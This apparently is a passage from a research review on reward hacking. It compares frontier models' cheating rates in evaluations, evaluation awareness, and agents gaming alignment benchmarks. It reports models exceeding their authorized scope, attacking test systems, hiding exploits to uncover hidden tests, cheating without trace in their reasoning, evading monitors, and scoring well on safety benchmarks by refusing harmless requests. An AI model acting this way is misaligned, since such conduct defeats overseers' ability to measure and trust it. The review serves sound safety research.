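| Directing self-driving cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task scored by average speed, smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to block the on-ramp, as in the simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, in which the agent adopts a different kind of behaviour that sharply raises the metric but lowers performance on the intended goal.

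A developer who followed the trend among the smaller agents would have had little warning. Checking the correlation between metric and goal would not have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most of the cases where the goal fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but every detector did at best slightly better than chance on at least one task.

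In four of the nine cases, however, larger agents did not perform worse on the goal. Capability and optimization pressure could also have different effects under the same metric. On Riverraid, when the metric gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not reduce performance on the goal, but longer training eventually did.

It is also hard to say how abrupt the transitions were, because Pan and colleagues' detection tests include only 10 to 23 agents for each metric, and a steep slope can look like a jump when so few sizes are tested. The change in the cars' behavior is better evidence of a real break than the shape of the graph.

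Gao and colleagues' smooth curves do not necessarily conflict with this, because they average over many questions, and results for single questions are much more erratic. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest metric score among 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a higher metric score but a much lower gold score, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. If each question goes wrong at a different point, the average can decline smoothly. An agent with a single task has no such average, so one newly available exploit can change its whole result. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that smooth forecasts are more reliable for many small, unrelated errors than for one large exploit.

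### A threshold for exploiting program tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang, who helped build the auditing contest described earlier, have since measured exploitation in larger language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), they trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests as the metric and a complete set as the goal. The incomplete tests had three known weaknesses. For example, a program could return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Nobody told the models about these weaknesses.

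At the end of training, the share of programs that passed the incomplete tests but almost entirely failed the complete ones rose with model size:

| Parameters | Share of exploits |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% |
| 7 billion | 48% |
| 14 billion | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as "threshold-like". The result supports the sceptics on the direction of the effect, because the more capable models exploited the tests more even though the metric and the training budget were the same for each size. It is weaker evidence about where the threshold lies. Three points fit a smooth S-shaped curve as well as a sudden step, and a developer could not have predicted the second figure from the first.

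They had more success forecasting exploitation within a training run. The share of problems the 14-billion-parameter model solved correctly peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. During training, they repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether weak tests would accept it, and how it would get past them. The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well reached 35% about 40 steps before exploits reached 25% of its own output.

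This warning was useful even when the model still looked well behaved. Among checkpoints with exploit rates under 5%, those that did worst on the questions reached 5% after 20 more steps, while those that did best reached 37%.

The method is limited as a forecast because Beigi and colleagues already had examples of the exploits to ask about, and they chose the 35% mark after seeing the results. The answers also can't be compared directly across models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better on the questions than the 14-billion-parameter model, but it exploited the tests 48% of the time, compared with 65% for the larger model.

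A model's training history also affected how quickly exploits increased. When the researchers switched a model that had learned to cheat to the complete tests, exploits fell to 3% of its output, but it could still explain them. After they restored the incomplete tests, exploits returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Two models with the same size, metric and current behaviour can therefore reach the turning point after very different amounts of training.

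### From a weaker optimizer to a stronger one

Developers can rely on a fitted curve for the next generation of models only if it still holds when the optimizer is more capable. The most encouraging evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same metric. The larger model started at a higher level and gained less, but performance on the goal peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the metric overstated that performance by almost the same amount.

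If that pattern continued, a developer could measure the turning point on a small model and apply it to a large one. But the evidence for the pattern covers only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down, possibly through sudden changes, once models can deliberately manipulate the metric.

Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models were more robust. Their 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while their 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to deteriorate and, under one training method, hardly did so at all. But in the training methods they used, the same network learns people's preferences and produces the answers, so a larger network is both a better metric and a stronger optimizer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A developer who scales up a model while keeping an old benchmark would get a stronger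 optimizer without a better metric.

Even the direction of change therefore varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues offer a general theory of reward hacking to explain why the problem gets worse as models become smarter. Beigi and colleagues' results and five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases are consistent with that premise, but the rest of the controlled evidence is not. A plausible reason is that capability does most harm when it lets a model find or carry out an exploit that weaker models could not. When the metric's errors are ordinary misjudgements that any model runs into, extra capability may make little difference or even help.

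None of these experiments fitted a curve to weaker models and then used it to forecast the turning point of a stronger one. Aouad and colleagues kept the model that produced the answers fixed and left policy training to future work. To test such a forecast directly, researchers would fit the curve on several small models, publish the predicted turning point for a much larger one, and only then train the larger model against the same metric. Even a successful prediction would cover only the exploits that the larger model was able to find.

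### When the goal is itself a model

The studies by Gao, Rafailov and Aouad and their colleagues use another language model's judgement as the "goal". This makes the experiments possible, since nobody could pay people to judge 60,000 answers to every question. But the studies therefore measure how far one model's judgement drifts from another's, and only indirectly how far it drifts from what people want.

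The metric and the gold model can share faults. Suppose both give long answers scores that are too high. Optimization then makes the answers longer and raises both scores, so the experiment shows continued improvement while readers get worse answers. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this gap between the gold model's scores and what people actually intend.

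The omission can move the turning point a long way. In the illustrative curve, the gold score is d(0.9 − 0.3d) and peaks at about 25 draws. If the gold model also overstates real quality by 0.1d², real quality is d(0.9 − 0.4d), which peaks at about nine draws. A developer who stopped at 25 would believe this was the best point, although real quality had been falling since about the ninth draw.

The rise and fall also occurs when no model judges the goal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where the goal is a correct final answer. A program also computes the goal in the experiments of Pan and Beigi and their colleagues. These studies give firmer evidence than those with model judges that optimizing a metric can reduce the goal itself.

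These results, however, come from tasks where developers could have optimized the goal directly. There is no answer key or complete set of tests for honesty or the absence of hidden aims. A gold model for honesty would have to detect deception that the metric misses, including deception by a model more capable than itself, and the curve would not show where the gold model stopped detecting it.

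## Whether more capable frontier models cheat more

In the controlled experiments, researchers enlarged models while keeping the metric and the training budget the same. When the metric was a set of incomplete program tests, larger models cheated far more. Released models also differ in training data and safety training, so it is harder to isolate the effect of capability by comparing them. But these comparisons include much stronger systems, and during 2026 several groups measured how often those systems cheat.

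### Cheating rates across released models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking skills by asking them to find a secret "flag" in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules to reach the flag by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system they were running on. Nobody prompted them to cheat. Another language model read the records and flagged the attempts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

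| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the differences depend substantially on how developers train their models. Each rate comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is up to about three percentage points even if the runs are independent, and chance could explain the order of the models within each company. The difference between the companies is harder to attribute to chance, since OpenAI's models cheated in 12.7% of runs overall and Anthropic's in 8.4%. Still, results from five recent models from two companies can't rule out an effect of capability over a wider range.

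*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did find a relation with capability, and stronger models did better. Coding agents attempted 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. They could see tests that checked each required feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might need both in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates, but every model had some gap.

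Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, though it can arise without any intent to cheat. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorized test inputs. Others wrote features that worked separately but not together, which may be poor engineering. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes of that kind, so its gap would shrink even if it were just as willing to cheat. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model acting as judge detected clear cases of cheating well, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. SpecBench is therefore evidence that stronger models' test results are more trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence that the models themselves are more honest.

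Task size matters too. Among the runs with the largest gaps (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, they could lose much of the improvement.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of such tests on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, and the rates in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* vary enormously:

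| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan (2026), which funds its public tests itself, found that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences among these seven mean little, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The differences between companies are far too large to come from a single scenario. Some of the most capable models available have the lowest rates, but they come from the same two companies, so the ranking could reflect those companies' training methods as easily as their models' capability.

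Other comparisons disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports that the coding company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which measures how readily models exploit test cases, also found more cheating in more capable models, except among Claude models. Rogero concludes that the evidence on how often models cheat is mixed, but that cheating becomes more sophisticated as models improve.

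### When the task has no honest solution

Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the tasks. On an impossible task every pass is an exploit, so developers use such tasks to see what a model does when honest work cannot succeed. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates, with and without an instruction not to hack:

| Impossible task | Model | No instruction | Told not to hack |
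|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, the newer and more capable model, cheated less in every comparison. But it cheated nearly five times as often on impossible coding tasks as in AISI's cyber tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own documents for two other models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures describe different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

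On a fixed benchmark, a more capable model can cheat less often than a weaker one even if both are equally likely to cheat on tasks they can't solve. Suppose two models never cheat on tasks they can solve and cheat on 40% of the tasks they can't. If the weaker model can solve half the tasks on a benchmark and the stronger one can solve 90%, the weaker model cheats on 20% of all tasks and the stronger one on 4%. If the developers then switch to a harder benchmark on which the stronger model can solve only half the tasks, its cheating rate rises to 20%.

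*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence that more capable frontier models cheat more. It tests 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. According to Rogero's review, models that didn't cheat on the standard versions of the tasks sometimes cheated on harder ones.

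OpenAI reports a much larger improvement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

The trade news site Forkast reports that in a different AISI test, run in simulated environments, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories. The attacks don't measure how often Astra would exceed its scope, but because they show what it can do, they make it more important to know whether the rate of zero holds outside OpenAI's own test.

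### How often models cheat and how much the score changes

How often a model cheats doesn't determine how much cheating distorts its score. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks and cheats successfully on ten, a cheating rate of 10%. If it could have solved those ten honestly, counting them as successes gives the correct score of 60, and counting them as failures gives 50. If it couldn't have, counting them as successes gives 70, and counting them as failures gives the correct score. To decide how to count the ten tasks, an evaluator would have to know what the model would have done without the exploit.

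METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

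| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors, so in this case the metric no longer did much to inform the decision it was meant to support.

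The distortion was apparently much smaller for an earlier model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article and so a weak source, gives GPT-5.4's horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with exploits counted, a ratio of about 2.3. Yet in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are different, but the comparison suggests that cheating can distort a measurement much more without becoming more common. A likely reason is that a more capable model can exploit longer tasks, where a few false successes greatly extend the estimated horizon.

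Retrieved answers cause similar uncertainty. In Cursor's review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which Rogero summarizes, an auditor model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known fix instead of working one out. The score is accurate if Opus could have solved all of those tasks itself, but it overstates the model's honest success rate by a factor of 2.7 if Opus could have solved none of them.

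Evaluators can limit the distortion by reading transcripts. AISI manually reviews them for all its published capability results and believes that no model has successfully cheated in those evaluations without being caught. Manual review slows evaluations and works only as long as reviewers can recognize the exploits.

### Evaluation awareness

The tests above can also lose validity without anyone training on them, if models recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but never cheats when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of all tests, its measured rate is 5%, and if it recognizes 95% of them, the rate falls to 0.5%. Developers would see an improvement even though the model still cheats on 10% of real tasks.

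Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than the company's earlier models. The model's internal representations also seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. According to Forkast, the AI safety group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

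The trend isn't uniform, however. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under test far less than GPT-5.5 did. Counting such remarks can't show whether the newer model was worse at recognizing tests or recognized them without saying so. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog summarizing an Anthropic system card, gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. About 24% of Claude's training episodes in easily gamed coding environments reportedly contained hidden signs that the model knew it was being graded.

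OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "metagaming" as a model reasoning in writing about how it will be graded or monitored. This becomes "oversight gaming" only if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. In one example OpenAI published, a model working on an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements.

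Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. All five models in AISI's study cheated when searching for a flag in a simulated environment, even though the task looks much like an exercise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they faced a scorer, which gave them a target. Evaluation awareness therefore threatens tests of good conduct, where a model gains by behaving well, more than tests of skill, where it gains by finding the answer. In a statement about Astra quoted by Transformer, Apollo said that given the higher rates of awareness, the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

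### Better training or better concealment

The low rates of the newest models have two plausible explanations. The first is AISI's interpretation that training largely determines how often a model cheats, and that capability has no consistent effect. OpenAI's recent models fit this view. In a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that users would strongly object to in about 0.25% of tasks, far more often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer. In a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model was more capable than the last, but misbehaviour rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then fell with Astra. Training can also raise the rate. Thaman associates reinforcement learning with more cheating, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models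 may have had opportunities during training to learn how to exploit loopholes.

On the other reading, some of the measured improvement is not real, because developers have trained models on situations like those in the tests and cheating has become harder to detect. OpenAI built its test of Astra in response to a known failure. Six days after publishing the system card, it revised the card to explain which evaluations it had built after training and to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability. The card also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to.

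Reading models' reasoning was already an unreliable way to detect cheating in AISI's study. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of 40% of its cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's monitor also read the models' actions, but if it caught all of GPT-5.4's attempts and only 55% of Mythos Preview's, the two models would have cheated equally often. AISI estimated how many attempts its monitor missed, but it based the estimate on examples of cheating that people had already found.

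There is also evidence against the concealment reading. Forkast notes that, according to the system card, monitors that see only a model's actions work better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, the model evaded monitoring mostly when researchers had instructed it to, which shows ability more than inclination.

Researchers need another kind of evidence besides the measured rate to decide between the readings, because a low rate may mean that cheating went undetected. METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect worse problems, and warned that far fewer visible faults in later models could be a reason for more concern. The existing data fit AISI's view that training has a large influence on the rate, but they don't show how much of the recent decline would remain if detection improved.

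Researchers could start by measuring how often the monitor catches each model. They would instruct each model to cheat on a known set of runs, mix these with ordinary runs, and record how many of the cheating runs the monitor finds. This would show whether stronger models are harder to catch, though models may cheat differently when instructed to than when unprompted.

Researchers could also build new tests after a model's training has ended, with exploits unlike those in any earlier test. If the model's cheating rate stays low, it has probably learned something general about staying within its task. If the rate jumps, training mostly taught it to avoid known exploits. Researchers would have to search for exploits equally thoroughly for every model. Anthropic warns that scenarios designed to reveal failures often contain details tailored to the models that researchers were studying, so a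 different model may look better only because nobody has found the version that would make it fail.

To separate the effects of training from those of capability, a developer would train several sizes of model with the same methods and test each on tasks matched to its ability, so that all of them fail equally often when working honestly. It would then compare versions of a single model with and without the training meant to prevent cheating. To check for evaluation awareness, it would compare how the models behave on these tests and on similar tasks in real use, judging by records of their actions rather than their explanations. Outsiders can do little of this alone. METR writes that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are just getting better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

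## What happened when alignment metrics were optimized

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a released model scores well because its developer trained it on similar tests. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately raising an alignment score and then measuring behaviour that the score leaves out. Anthropic and researchers in its fellowship programme have run several such experiments since November 2025.

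### Safety training that worked only in chat

In the November 2025 study, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do so. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

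The researchers then tried to correct the model with standard methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Afterwards, the model seemed aligned in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the problem was gone.

A test that covers both chat and coding can also mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of chats and 20% of coding tasks, and safety training cuts the chat rate to 1% but leaves the coding rate unchanged. On a test of 95% chats and 5% coding tasks, the measured rate falls from 20% to about 2%, but programmers see no improvement.

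Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. The Decoder reports that this greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat stops associating cheating with deception and sabotage. The model can still exploit the flawed coding tests, but learning to do so causes less misbehaviour elsewhere.

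### Recovering a performance gap

In April 2026, AI agents did the optimizing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(accuracy of the strong model with weak teaching − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers − accuracy of the weak model)

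If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

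The agents could submit predictions to the hidden test as often as they liked, which makes a hidden test less reliable. They also tried to game it by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping lucky runs, working out hidden answers from changes in the score and finding correct answers without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

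The best method also worked on other subjects. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human result. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. These tests are better evidence than the original score because the researchers allowed only minor tuning when they moved a method to a new subject.

A held-out test doesn't always expose an exploit. In mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues found that methods relying on accidental patterns also did well on questions from a different source, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. They recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

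The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the trial reveals little about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect they extracted too weak a signal from the production model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. A high score on small models did not predict an improvement on this larger one, though the trial doesn't show that the score is useless.

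### Ten alignment failures as targets

The performance gap measures a technique for supervising models, not whether a model is aligned. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) optimized alignment benchmarks directly. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, usually one at a time. They devised training methods for small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each limited to about 30 minutes on one processor.

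Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a benchmark.

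For sycophancy, the best method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score was 26.4%, which implies about 8% on the third benchmark. The arithmetic mean of the three would have been about 36%.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They could not train on answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. They also held out one benchmark per failure and never told the agents about it.

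For deception, the agents optimized three parts of MASK, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench. One agent's method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. This teaches the model to state its belief, so it doesn't directly encourage the evasive answers that MASK's scoring rule permits.

According to Anthropic, the share of the gap that the agents closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked for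 training models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The hidden benchmarks are a fairly easy test because the researchers chose them to involve the same kind of failure as the visible ones. For example, the hidden benchmark for deception covers models that lie under pressure, but not models that lie because they have been told to. The hidden benchmark for power seeking was just a different set of games from one of the visible benchmarks.

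On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers closed 20%. But the researchers' figure is an average over all six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 methods.

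Alongside the gains, scores for following instructions, which the target didn't include, fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to be noise, and the researchers' check would generally reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the tests shared a model and therefore a baseline, so the actual odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

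### One benchmark alone

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with a single benchmark as the target. In one run, the agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data a model processes. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the target benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means the model did worse on that benchmark than before training.

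A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three teams of eight agents optimized a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap, depending on the team. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it hadn't seen, which were the best available measure of the goal. The average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

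Some methods scored well by making the model refuse more often. Methods optimized for the HarmBench benchmark closed 80.1% of the gap if they failed a check on harmless requests, compared with 28.6% if they passed. In an extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required at least 58%. This supports the premise that optimizing for high scores favours cases where the metric gives too high a score.

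Using several benchmarks helps because an exploit specific to one does little for the others. But a model that refuses everything would do well on any number of jailbreak benchmarks, since they all reward refusal. To rule out that exploit, developers need a measurement that penalizes it, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Whether the audits keep improving

If the target had a turning point, Petri's ratings should improve at first and then get worse as the target score rises. Chen and colleagues looked for such a pattern by auditing four methods from different points in the ranking for each of two failures. Lower ratings are safer:

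| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. The paper's main text says that audit results improve as the target score rises, but the evidence for this is weak in the upper half.

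The table also doesn't show a turning point. Each rating is an average of 100 audits. Given the reported margins of error, the top method for deception could be about 1.1 points worse than the middle one or about 0.65 points better. The researchers suggest that training on the benchmarks may not improve safety any further, that such small models may be near their limit, or that progress may continue too slowly to detect by comparing four methods.

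The deception method near the bottom of the ranking had a positive target score, so the metric ranked it above the untrained model, but it did significantly worse than that model in the Petri audit. If the audit is accurate, this is a failure of faithful ranking.

In another experiment, the researchers repeated two of the searches but allowed only methods that a language model judged to be novel. For sycophancy, the best novel method had a higher target score than the best method from the ordinary search but did worse in the audit, where it barely outperformed the untrained model. For power seeking, the best novel method matched the target score of the best ordinary one and did much better in the audit. Methods with similar target scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they work elsewhere.

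### When the audit becomes the target

No models in these tests had been optimized for the audit, so it could serve as a held-out measurement. In a separate experiment on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues optimized for the audit directly, so it was no longer held out. For each model, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve Petri's ratings on ten kinds of harm at once. The researchers rejected models that became incoherent, showed more awareness of being tested, refused more harmless requests or got significantly worse on any of the ten harms.

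| Model | Best accepted score | Best rejected score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| 72 billion parameters | 38.7 | 54.4 |

For both models, every submission that outscored the winner had failed the check on harmless requests. A developer who chose the highest audit score would have released a less helpful model each time. The rejected models weren't necessarily unsafe, and some of their gains may have been real. The highest-scoring rejected model at 32 billion parameters averaged 1.87 for excessive refusal, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (worst).

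Even the two accepted winners had average ratings for excessive refusal slightly above the check's cut-off, and they passed only because the check allowed for sampling error. The same may have happened with the tests of instruction-following. When a check only has to be passed, optimization can let performance decline as far as the check tolerates.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general ability. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for Petri scores, and Petri also measured the result, so no independent test confirms the improvement. The comparison also covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5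 was trying to reduce.

### How research agents pursue a score

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without finding a better method. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review the records of 1,601 attempts, and they excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which it confirmed cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

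The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. In AISI's tests, however, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 usually cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning. If developers trained agents against a monitor that reads their reasoning, the monitor's verdict would become another metric, and the agents could improve it by not writing down their plans.

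An agent can also pursue a metric too faithfully without breaking any rule. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that organized Amazon's books into nested groups and was scored on how similar the books in each group were. The agent raised its score by creating more, smaller groups, until many of the deepest ones contained a single book. The researchers restricted the design and added other measures, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their criteria at once. They conclude that the criteria conflicted and that the agent never questioned whether it had the right metric.

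In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found that agents respond differently to the same metric. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to identify Quran verses in faulty speech transcripts. Each agent had three runs and could see the test set. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude's, largely because Codex had stored 19 to 41 verse identifiers per run in its code, while Claude had stored none.

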